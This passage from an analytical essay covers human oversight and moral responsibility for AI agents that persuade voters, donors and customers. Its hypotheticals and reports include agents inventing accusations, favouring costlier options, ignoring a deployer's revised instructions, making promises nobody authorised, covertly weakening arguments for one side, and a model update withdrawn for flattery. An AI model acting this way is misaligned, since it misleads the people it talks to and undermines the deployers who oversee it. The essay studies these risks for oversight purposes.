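The 130,000 hours of review led to only 2,200 hours of coaching and training, less than half an hour per employee. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an employee's performance score, while call times and keeping to schedule counted for 45%. A fault in software may be easier to fix than a habit shared by thousands of employees, but a vendor that judges its AI agent by donations or support scores could also neglect accuracy.

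### Searching the records

Despite these problems, people can examine an agent's conversations far more thoroughly than a canvasser's. Nobody normally records what a volunteer says on a doorstep, but an organization can keep all of an agent's messages in a searchable archive. This is the best argument that people can supervise AI persuasion. When auditors examined Canada's tax agency in 2017, they couldn't check the answers it gave callers about their own accounts because its phone system couldn't record calls. In 2025 they could listen to recordings, which revealed what the agency's reviewers had missed.

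If a voter complains that the agent lied about the hospital, staff can search all 35,000 conversations for "hospital" and read only the matches. There might be 700, which would take 58 hours to read, and staff would find nearly everyone who had heard the claim.

Supervisors can also use records to find patterns that no single transcript shows. A travel site could count how often its agent recommends the more expensive of two similar hotels. Each recommendation might look reasonable, but if the agent picks the more expensive one 90% of the time, somebody should find out why. Supervisors could hardly do this with human sales staff unless they recorded every conversation.

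However, staff can only search for problems they have thought of. A search for "hospital" won't find a false claim about a school. An AI can read the whole archive and suggest other problems, but it will have the same weaknesses as a checker. The archive also needs to include the documents, instructions and model version behind each reply, or staff may find the error but not its cause. In a survey by Sinch, which sells messaging software, 16% of cases where businesses had withdrawn agents that talked to customers were because they couldn't work out what had gone wrong, according to University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*.

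Complete records also put the audience's privacy at risk. Anyone who searched the archive for "racism" could read the story of the woman who told Vector's agent about her parents' racism. A campaign can hide names and phone numbers from most reviewers and delete the transcripts once the election and any disputes are over. Deleting them sooner would protect her better, but the campaign may lose the only proof of what its agent told someone else.

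### Handing over, stopping and correcting

People who think an agent is wrong can help catch the error if they can reach a human. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 87% of customers said that companies using generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human. GOV.UK Chat doesn't yet offer this, though its developers plan to. If 5% of Vector's 35,000 conversations went to a person for ten minutes each, staff would spend about 290 hours on them.

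The people who most need help may not ask for it, since a voter who believes a false claim has no reason to complain. Software can hand some conversations to a person without being asked. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its checker blocks three actions in a row. A campaign's software could similarly pass a voter to a staff member after its checker rejects three replies in a row, or when the voter seems distressed.

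The deployer needs to be able to stop the agent quickly when a fault is serious. If an agent holds 1,000 conversations a day and misinforms people in 2% of them, a deployer that reviews transcripts daily will find the fault after about 20 people have been misinformed, while one that reviews them monthly may find it after 600. Stopping the agent also deprives the campaign of the other 980 conversations a day, so it helps to be able to switch off one subject, such as the hospital, without switching off everything.

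In Sinch's survey of 2,527 senior managers, 74% said they had rolled back or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. The figure was 81% among organisations with the most developed oversight. That could mean the oversight didn't prevent problems, or that these organisations were better at noticing them.

Stopping the agent doesn't help people it has already misinformed. When a reviewer at Canada's tax agency found that an employee had given a caller wrong information, nobody contacted the caller to correct it. A texting campaign has every voter's number and a copy of what the agent said, so it could send a correction the same day to all 700 people except those who had opted out of its texts. The campaign might be reluctant, because the correction would tell voters that the candidate had voted to close their hospital. A correction may not fully undo the persuasion, but it lets voters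 reconsider before they vote.

### What one supervisor would need

A small deployer can do most of this by reading the transcripts. Ace Parsi's campaign had about 400 conversations, which one person could read in 33 hours.

A larger deployer needs a named person with enough time. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 conversations a week and writes 5,000 messages. Its checker will raise about 100 false alarms, which take a little over 3 hours to review. Reading 60 random conversations takes another 5 hours, and asking the agent test questions might take 2, for a total of about 10 hours a week. If a fault affects 2% of conversations, the sample would have a 70% chance of revealing it within one week and a 91% chance within two. The 10 to 15 minutes a week that Givzey advertises for managing an agent is only enough to read two or three conversations.

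The supervisor also needs the complete records, including those held by the vendor, and the authority to stop the agent without first asking the vendor or the fundraising director. The deployer should secure both in its contract with the vendor, because a supervisor who has to wait a week for transcripts will see most problems too late to stop them. The supervisor's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on how much money the agent raises, because someone who would lose a bonus by stopping it in the last week of a campaign has a reason to put off dealing with a problem.

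## Who is morally responsible when no person chose the words?

Suppose a campaign's AI agent falsely tells a voter that the rival candidate once took bribes. Nothing in the campaign's documents mentions bribes, nobody told the agent to accuse her, and nobody read the message before it went out. The law can make an organisation pay for what its agent wrote even if nobody there deserves blame. But the rival may want to know whose fault it was, and everyone involved can truthfully say they didn't write it.

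### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that in cases like this there may be nobody to blame. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Nobody who builds or runs a machine that learns can predict and control its particular acts well enough to meet that condition.
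3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for those acts.

With ordinary machines, we can tell whether the operator or the maker is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The maker of a more complicated machine explains in the manual what to expect, which passes control to the operator.

A machine that learns can do things its manual doesn't describe. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted that wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

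In the bribery case, the developer trained the language model without any knowledge of this election. The vendor designed its software to keep to approved documents, and the campaign manager supplied accurate ones. None of them could have foreseen this accusation. Most philosophers in the debate also assume that the machine itself can't be blamed, because punishment and disapproval mean nothing to it.

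Matthias is most concerned about machines that keep learning while people use them. A campaign agent usually runs on a model that stays the same from one conversation to the next, so staff can test it before launch, but they still can't predict every sentence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can also arise without learning, when many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

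### Blame for running the risk

A manager can know that some voters will probably hear a false accusation, even if she can't know which ones, because even a low error rate is likely to produce some errors over thousands of conversations. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But the manager had full control over the act of launching the agent. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings.

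The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks we needn't worry much about them. He argues that a person is clearly to blame if their negligence, recklessness or malice leads an autonomous system to cause harm. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that people can't be expected to foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. But by his own definition, a machine isn't truly autonomous if its maker had any input into the particular act. A campaign agent follows instructions and draws on documents that people chose, so Champagne's objection probably doesn't apply to it.

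He also argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. He may be right, but this doesn't establish how serious the problem is.

Suppose two campaigns use the same agent with equal care, and in one of them the agent falsely accuses a rival of taking a bribe. If managers are blamed for the risk they ran, both deserve the same blame, which is odd because only one rival was harmed. The same puzzle arises when two people drive drunk and only one hits somebody, so it is not a special reason to doubt responsibility for AI.

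Responsibility is harder to assign when the people running a campaign took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's comparison with a bridge that collapses even though its builders did everything they reasonably could. Nobody is to blame, and Simpson and Müller think society can accept this if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers shouldn't decide this alone.

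The comparison is also weaker for campaigns. People who bear the risk of a bridge collapsing usually get to use it, but a rival candidate gets nothing from an agent that may slander her. The campaign could also have the agent decline all questions about her. Matthias says we can't do without learning machines for planetary exploration or automated medical diagnosis, but it is hard to say the same about texting voters.

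### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect creates responsibility gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. Champagne mentions similar proposals, in which someone accepts blame before or after a machine acts.

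A campaign manager could announce before launch that she will answer for everything the agent writes as if she had written it. The rival would then know whom to call, and the manager would have a strong reason to test what the agent says about other candidates. Nyholm has also suggested thinking of people as the supervisors of autonomous systems. That idea fits this arrangement well, because we often expect supervisors to deal with mistakes they didn't make.

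Taking responsibility doesn't make the manager guilty of slander. A parent who apologises and pays for a window their child broke has taken responsibility for it, but did not break it. The manager's announcement gives the rival someone who owes her an explanation, a correction and an apology, but it may not give her someone who deserves punishment.

The announcement also means little without consequences. A manager who "takes full responsibility" but keeps her job and bonus and goes on using the agent has given up nothing. Champagne thinks companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences for harm. Who volunteers matters too, because a campaign could ask a junior employee to accept responsibility for a system they can't change.

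### Is it only a problem of proof?

Sometimes a person is at fault and nobody can find out who. A staff member might have uploaded a satirical article about the rival by mistake, and the agent might have repeated it as fact. If the campaign kept complete records, an investigator could find the article and the person who uploaded it.

Better records may not identify a culprit, because they may show that the documents were accurate, the instructions were sensible, and the model made up the bribe anyway. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first concerns knowledge and fits the case of the uploaded article, whereas the invented bribe looks more like a failure of control.

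Some of the disagreement is also about what we should mean by "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds, and AI can create a gap in each:

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong one intended, knew about or could control | Everyone has a reasonable excuse for the accusation |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The manager can't tell the rival why the agent accused her |
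| Public accountability | Officials explaining their conduct to the public | A legislator's office can't explain its automated replies because the vendor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | Seeing to it that harm doesn't happen | Nobody thought it was their job to test what the agent says about rivals |

Matthias's argument concerns culpability, so even if it succeeds, the manager can still explain why the campaign used an agent, how it tested the agent and what it did after the complaint. She can do this without knowing how the model produced the sentence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that making AI explainable is neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps.

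The gap in active responsibility is probably the easiest to close, because the campaign can give someone the job. Doing so also narrows the gap in culpability, since a person who was assigned to test the agent and didn't has a much weaker excuse. So does a manager who told the agent to "do whatever hurts her most". In the die-rolling experiments on delegation, people cheated more readily when they could leave the dishonest part unstated, but they were still to blame.

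### The moral crumple zone

A campaign under pressure may blame whoever was closest to the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Amid confusing alarms, one of them raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the sensors, which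 Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

Elish argues that, whatever mistakes the operators in her examples made, engineers, managers and regulators had created a system in which people had to take over suddenly in an emergency, something people do badly. When the system failed, the pilots seemed to be at fault rather than the technology.

Elish thinks crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but its operators largely escaped blame. The public didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had found fault with the manufacturer.

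In a campaign, the person most at risk may be a volunteer who approves the agent's texts all evening. People doing similar work become much worse at catching errors as a session goes on. If the volunteer approves the bribery claim, the campaign can announce within an hour that it has dismissed the person responsible, and keep using the agent. The volunteer deserves some of the blame for approving a serious accusation without checking it. But the campaign decided how many messages the volunteer had to approve, and could have known that some errors would be missed.

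Someone who takes most of the blame isn't always in a crumple zone. Steve Kramer received the largest penalty for the fake Biden calls, but he had written the script and ordered them.

### Meaningful human control

If a tired volunteer isn't really in control of an agent, what would control require? Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed an answer for the debate about autonomous weapons. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" and do nothing more than press a button when a light comes on. For control to be meaningful, they require two conditions:

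- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or running it. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's fuller version, this person must understand what the system can and can't do, know that others may rightly hold them responsible, and be able to live up to that role.

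Suppose a campaign manager receives a transcript of each of her agent's 35,000 conversations. The transcripts inform her, but by themselves they don't help satisfy the tracking condition. An agent that invents bribes will keep inventing them while she receives the evidence. Tracking requires the agent's behaviour to change when she has a reason to change it. If she decides that it should say nothing about her rival's finances, it should stop discussing them, and if the rival's record changes, its answers should change too.

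It also matters which of her reasons the agent tracks, because she wants both to win and to be honest. An agent that a vendor has tuned to raise support scores may respond very well to her aim of winning and hardly at all to her aim of being honest.

The manager probably fails the tracing condition too. Reading the transcripts would take her about 2,900 hours. If she believes a vendor's assurance that the agent discusses only approved material, she also doesn't understand the agent's limits. Someone at the vendor may understand those limits but not feel responsible for what happens to the rival. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn about a similar split in self-driving cars, where the designers may be able to prevent accidents but not motivated to, while the drivers may be motivated but unable.

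A different manager could pass both tests after reading only a few hundred transcripts. She would have asked the agent hundreds of questions about her rival before launch, learned how often it made things up, and kept the power to block a subject or switch the agent off. She would also know that she must answer for its mistakes.

These conditions are still vague, because reasonable people can disagree about how much understanding is enough. They also don't guarantee that someone is culpable for every error. An agent may still invent a bribe once, even if its manager is well informed and has good controls. But someone could explain what happened and prevent a repetition, and that person would have had a fair chance to prevent the error in the first place.

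### Can an agent promise or apologise?

When an agent describes a rival's record, its claim is true or false no matter who makes it. Promises, apologies and appeals for trust are different because they commit the speaker to something. A language model can write "I promise" or "I'm sorry", but it is less clear that anyone has promised or apologised.

There is a good case that organisations can delegate these commitments, because they do so all the time. When a spokesperson says that a railway will refund its passengers, the railway has made the promise, and the spokesperson doesn't owe anyone a refund. If the railway sends the same promise to 10,000 passengers in a form letter, it has made 10,000 promises, even if no employee has read the passengers' names. The promise seems to depend on somebody with the authority to promise refunds deciding to do so, and on the railway intending to pay,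 so an AI agent could deliver it as well as a letter could.

The case against delegation is that an AI agent may make promises nobody has decided to make. Suppose a candidate's agent promises one voter that she will keep the local hospital open and another that she will cut its budget to lower taxes. The candidate can't intend to keep promises she has never heard of, and she may be unable to keep both. She could read the transcripts later and decide to honour one of the promises. Until then, a voter who relies on the agent's promise is relying on an intention that nobody has. A human spokesperson can ask whether the organisation means a statement before making it, and can refuse to make it.

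The use of form letters is therefore a much better argument for letting an AI system deliver a promise than for letting it decide to make one. A court may still hold a shop to a promise that nobody there intended to make, but it does so to protect the customer.

Apologies are harder to delegate, because someone has to recognise that they did wrong and regret it. If a voter challenges the agent about the bribes and it replies, "I'm sorry, that was false", the correction is useful. But if nobody at the campaign knows about the accusation, nobody regrets it, and the rival hasn't received an apology. The comparison with form letters is also less helpful here, because people may accept a standard apology for a late train, but few would accept one for a surgeon's mistake.

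A defender of delegation could reply that executives often read out apologies their lawyers wrote, and some executives mean what they read. That is true, and it suggests that who wrote the words matters less than whether someone who knows about the wrong adopts them as their own. An AI system could draft the candidate's apology to her rival, and it would still be hers if she understood what had happened, agreed with every sentence and sent it herself.

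Whether an appeal for trust makes sense depends on who makes it. "You can trust me" invites a voter to rely on the speaker's honesty and goodwill, but an AI agent has no reputation of its own to lose. "You can trust our campaign" makes more sense, provided people at the campaign will answer for it if that trust is misplaced. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people build trust partly by asking each other for reasons and giving them. An agent can write a plausible reason for the candidate's vote on the hospital, but that may not be why she voted that way.

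There is a little evidence that people treat commitments as something between persons. Borrowers at the Chinese lender were less likely to keep a promise to pay when they had made it to an AI. But the study didn't test how much people would rely on a promise from an AI.

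## What do organisations lose when software keeps the relationship?

An organisation can lose control of its relationships without noticing, because the AI agent keeps answering people and the weekly reports keep arriving. "Loss of human control" is too vague to check, but it can be broken into four questions that an organisation can test:

| Question | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Does anyone know what the agent has said and promised? | Pick ten people at random and ask staff what the agent told them |
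| Could staff take over? | Switch the agent off for a day and have staff answer |
| Can the organisation change the agent's aim? | Give it a new aim and see whether its messages change |
| Could the organisation leave its vendor or developer? | Try doing the same work with another vendor's agent or another model |

An organisation can have access to all of its AI agent's conversations and still depend on the company that supplies the agent. Ace Parsi's campaign could read all of its roughly 400 conversations, but it might struggle to replace the agent if the agent's vendor closed a week before the election.

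### Scores and summaries in place of memory

A fundraiser who has visited a donor for ten years knows things about her that nobody wrote down. When an AI agent keeps the relationship, staff know only what they read, and with thousands of conversations they will mostly read summaries and scores.

Two voters might both get a support score of 20, one because she disagrees with the candidate about abortion and the other because she resents getting texts from a chatbot. A phone call might win back the second voter, but the score doesn't distinguish her from the first. Summaries can also leave out promises. Suppose an agent tells a widow that the university will name a bench after her husband, and the summary reads "interested in memorial giving". The next person who calls her won't know about the bench unless they read the transcript.

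Some managers want this distance. Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that David Sandström, marketing chief of the Swedish payments company Klarna, made an AI clone of himself for employees to phone when they were angry about budget cuts. He designed it to apologise quickly and accept responsibility. "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore," he said. Klarna then built a bot modelled on its chief executive to take feedback from customers.

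People may tell a bot things they wouldn't say to an executive in person, so Klarna could learn from calls to these phone lines if staff study them. Otherwise, callers get an apology, but nobody at the company knows what they were upset about.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna is also the best-known example of a company that moved customer service to AI and then partly reversed the move. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, CX Dive reports. Klarna said the assistant could do the work of more than 700 full-time agents. The company had frozen most hiring outside engineering the year before, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

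In February 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that humans do. Three months later, he said the company had focused too much on cost when organising customer service and had ended up with "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reports. Klarna began testing a scheme in which people log in from home to answer customers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski saying that customers must know there will always be a human if they want one.

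This was a smaller change than it sounds. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and Klarna had never relied on AI alone, since it hoped the new recruits would replace a few thousand human agents who worked for outside contractors. Klarna also kept shrinking. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reports that Siemiatkowski said in June 2025 that the workforce had fallen from 5,500 to 3,000 in two years. By February 2026, he expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. But he said Klarna would keep the people who deal with big clients such as Nike and Shein, because those relationships need "a human connection".

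None of these reports explains what was wrong with the service. Klarna's own figures suggest that it improved after the chatbot's launch, with response times 82% better and repeat issues down 25%. Perhaps these figures don't measure something customers cared about, or perhaps Siemiatkowski was partly criticising the outsourced human service. Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence that customers reject AI, though it is better evidence that a company can meet its targets for speed and cost and still be unhappy with the result.

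Klarna estimates that it would need about 700 more people if the assistant failed. That may be too low, because each of them would have to handle about 3,300 of the 2.3 million monthly chats, or one every three minutes of the working day. Klarna at least has people who know how to do the work, both among its contractors' staff and among its new recruits.

A small charity may have nobody in reserve. Siemiatkowski says about 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. If a team of ten fundraisers lost people at that rate and didn't replace them, about five would remain after three years and about three after five years. Those who stayed might have spent years watching an agent instead of talking to donors. Even skilled staff can't always repair a relationship. At the Chinese lender, borrowers whom the AI had called first kept missing more payments after people took over.

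### Changing the aim, or the vendor

A deployer can usually rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes, but the agent may not follow them well. A charity could tell its agent to stop asking recently bereaved people for money. If the vendor has trained the model to produce conversations that end in donations, the agent may keep asking, and the charity may need the vendor to retrain it.

An agent can also change when the deployer wants it to stay the same, because the developer updates the underlying model. If a charity's vendor had switched from OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version, which was more persuasive but less accurate, the charity's fundraising agent could have behaved differently even though the charity hadn't edited its instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew another update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.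 Vendors can often choose to stay on a fixed version, but developers eventually retire old versions, so this mostly gives vendors time to test the new one.

To leave a vendor, a deployer needs the transcripts, the agent's instructions and the list of people who have opted out. Without the transcripts, the new agent will greet a long-standing donor as a stranger, and without the list it will text people who have already replied STOP. The vendor may not want to hand over the instructions because they can contain a large part of what it sells, such as Vector Political's version of deep canvassing.

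Klarna's chief executive recommends building knowledge inside the company before committing fully to outside suppliers, according to Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. Most charities can't afford engineers like Klarna's, but they can still keep their own copy of the records and write questions to test any replacement software.

### Developers can choose which side to help

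Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company that built the best AI systems could tilt a contest between two rival campaigns by deciding which positions its models will produce arguments for. Influence would then shift to the developer, even if every campaign had equal access to the systems.

Suppose both sides of a referendum on rent control use the same model, and each holds 35,000 conversations. The model changes 4 votes per 100 conversations for one side and 3 for the other, because it adds more caveats to the second side's arguments:

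35,000 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 350 votes

The campaigns would probably not notice, since neither can read the other's transcripts. The developer might not know either, because the difference could be an accident of training. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test for it.

Some refusals are welcome, such as refusing to tell people the wrong date for an election. When a model refuses openly, a campaign can look for another one, but it gets no warning if the model writes a weaker argument than it could. A campaign could check for this by having the model argue both sides and measuring how much each argument changes people's views.

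Open models and competition between developers limit this power. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. But a group that depends on a single developer could lose that help when the developer changes its policy.

### When people suspect that a machine wrote it

A policy argument is barely weaker when readers are told that AI wrote it. A personal message loses more, because part of its value is that someone took the trouble to write it.

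Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by AI. Those who were told that a person had written it found it more empathetic and supportive than the others did. However, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it lower, so an organisation's messages can be less well received when it uses AI, even if it never discloses this.

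Suspicion can also hurt people who don't use AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people chat using software that suggested replies they could choose to send. People who used more suggestions seemed more cooperative to their partners, but people whose partners suspected them of using suggestions seemed less cooperative. A fundraiser who writes every word herself could lose some goodwill if donors know that her university also uses an agent.

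An earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles suggests that mixing AI-written and human-written text can reduce trust. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted hosts about equally whether they believed AI had written all the profiles or none of them. When they believed some were written by AI and some by people, they placed less trust in the hosts they suspected of using AI.

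These experiments measured how people felt about strangers' messages. They don't show whether a ten-year donor would stop giving, which is what a university would most want to know.

### Who keeps a secret told to an agent?

The woman who told Vector's agent about her parents' racism wrote that she had "decided to let somebody in", according to Marty Santalucia of Vector. She may not have known that he was watching, or that the campaign could get a transcript. The companies supplying the software and the language model may also have handled her words. Santalucia told the story to CBS News, which did not name her or report whether she had agreed to this.

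The agent is meant to connect people's experiences to the campaign's cause, so it could use her story to persuade her during the same conversation. Afterwards, the story could affect her support score, go into a file that another campaign buys, or help train the next agent.

Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 of their transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute did not let them share the rest because transcripts often contain personal data, and because anyone could train more persuasive AI on transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion had moved. A vendor with 35,000 transcripts and a support score for each has similar, though less informative, data.

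American voters may have little legal protection. California's main privacy law, for example, applies to for-profit businesses and not to campaigns, so a voter there may have to rely on whatever the campaign has promised.

A human canvasser could also repeat the woman's story, but would remember only a few such stories and couldn't hand over exact copies of thousands. A reasonable limit would be to use what people say only in ways they would expect. The woman might expect a call from the campaign about racism, but probably not that her story would train a sales agent. When a conversation turns personal, the campaign's agent could remind the voter that staff can read it, and ask whether to leave the story out of the summary.

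### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers see these losses as a small part of a much larger loss of human influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, and that this "gradual disempowerment" could become permanent. One of their reasons is that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people to function.

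A candidate who needs 200 volunteers has to care what they think. If she abandons a policy they believe in, they may stop knocking on doors, but an AI agent will keep texting. Shop assistants who hear the same complaint forty times a day will probably tell their manager, while an agent might apologise each time without reporting it. Voters and customers can still take their votes and money elsewhere, but the organisation learns less from that, and learns it later.

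Customers are beginning to delegate too. In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for an assistant that shops, handles returns and drafts emails for customers (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*). Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026) reports that retailers worry about such agents because the agents are harder to win over with advertising or better service. If a shop's agent sells a sofa to a customer's agent, both the shop's staff and the customer might be unable to say why that sofa was chosen.

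In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either assume AI that doesn't do what people want or end with power concentrated among fewer people. The AI's owners would still earn the profits, and people with money would still decide what to buy. He also expects people to respond to problems as they appear, since by definition these would appear gradually. If he is right, the candidate, her donors and the developer would probably gain influence while her volunteers lost it.

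Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or what happens to it. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence buyers who have far more money. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through rebellions, executions and the fear of more, rather than quietly.

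*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the related criticism that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as public resistance and political conflict. Such resistance has already appeared in customer service, where Klarna began hiring people again, and in politics, where California banned the use of AI to impersonate people who write to public agencies. But Klarna's AI still answered two-thirds of inquiries afterwards, so resistance can succeed without returning most conversations to people.

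The evidence so far on customers and voters fits Davidson's view better than the prediction that everyone will lose control. The shops, lenders and campaigns in these cases still decide what their agents are for. The people losing influence are mainly the staff and volunteers who used to talk to customers and voters.

### What was there to lose?

Many of these relationships were impersonal long before AI, so a village shopkeeper who knows every customer is the wrong comparison. A customer who phoned a large company ten years ago might have reached a stranger at a contractor's call centre, who read from a script and looked her up in a database. That person might have left by the time she called again. Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents worked for other companies, so replacing them with software does little damage to personal bonds.

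People may even feel better heard by an agent than by the people it replaces. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told CBS News that some voters don't want to talk to an organiser at the door but would talk to a chatbot, and that campaigns should respect this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people rated the AI as more empathetic than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, people found it more human-like, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points out of 100. Long, prompt answers seem to have mattered more than human-likeness in making people feel understood.

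But feeling understood for ten minutes is different from having someone at the organisation who will remember you. Organisations with lasting relationships, such as universities with long-standing donors, therefore have more to lose than companies whose staff were reading from scripts.

An agent can also start a relationship that a person then takes over. Parsi, for example, phoned the voters the agent had marked as opponents. He was born under an authoritarian government in Iran, and told CBS News that many politicians speak only to people who agree with them. If 40 of the 400 conversations were with opponents, he could call each of them for ten minutes in less than seven hours.

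At the same rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would require nearly 600 hours of calls. No candidate has that much time, but phone bankers could make most of the calls. The candidate could make 50 of them, chosen at random. She would hear some of what the scores leave out, and those voters could ask her whether she meant what her agent had told them.
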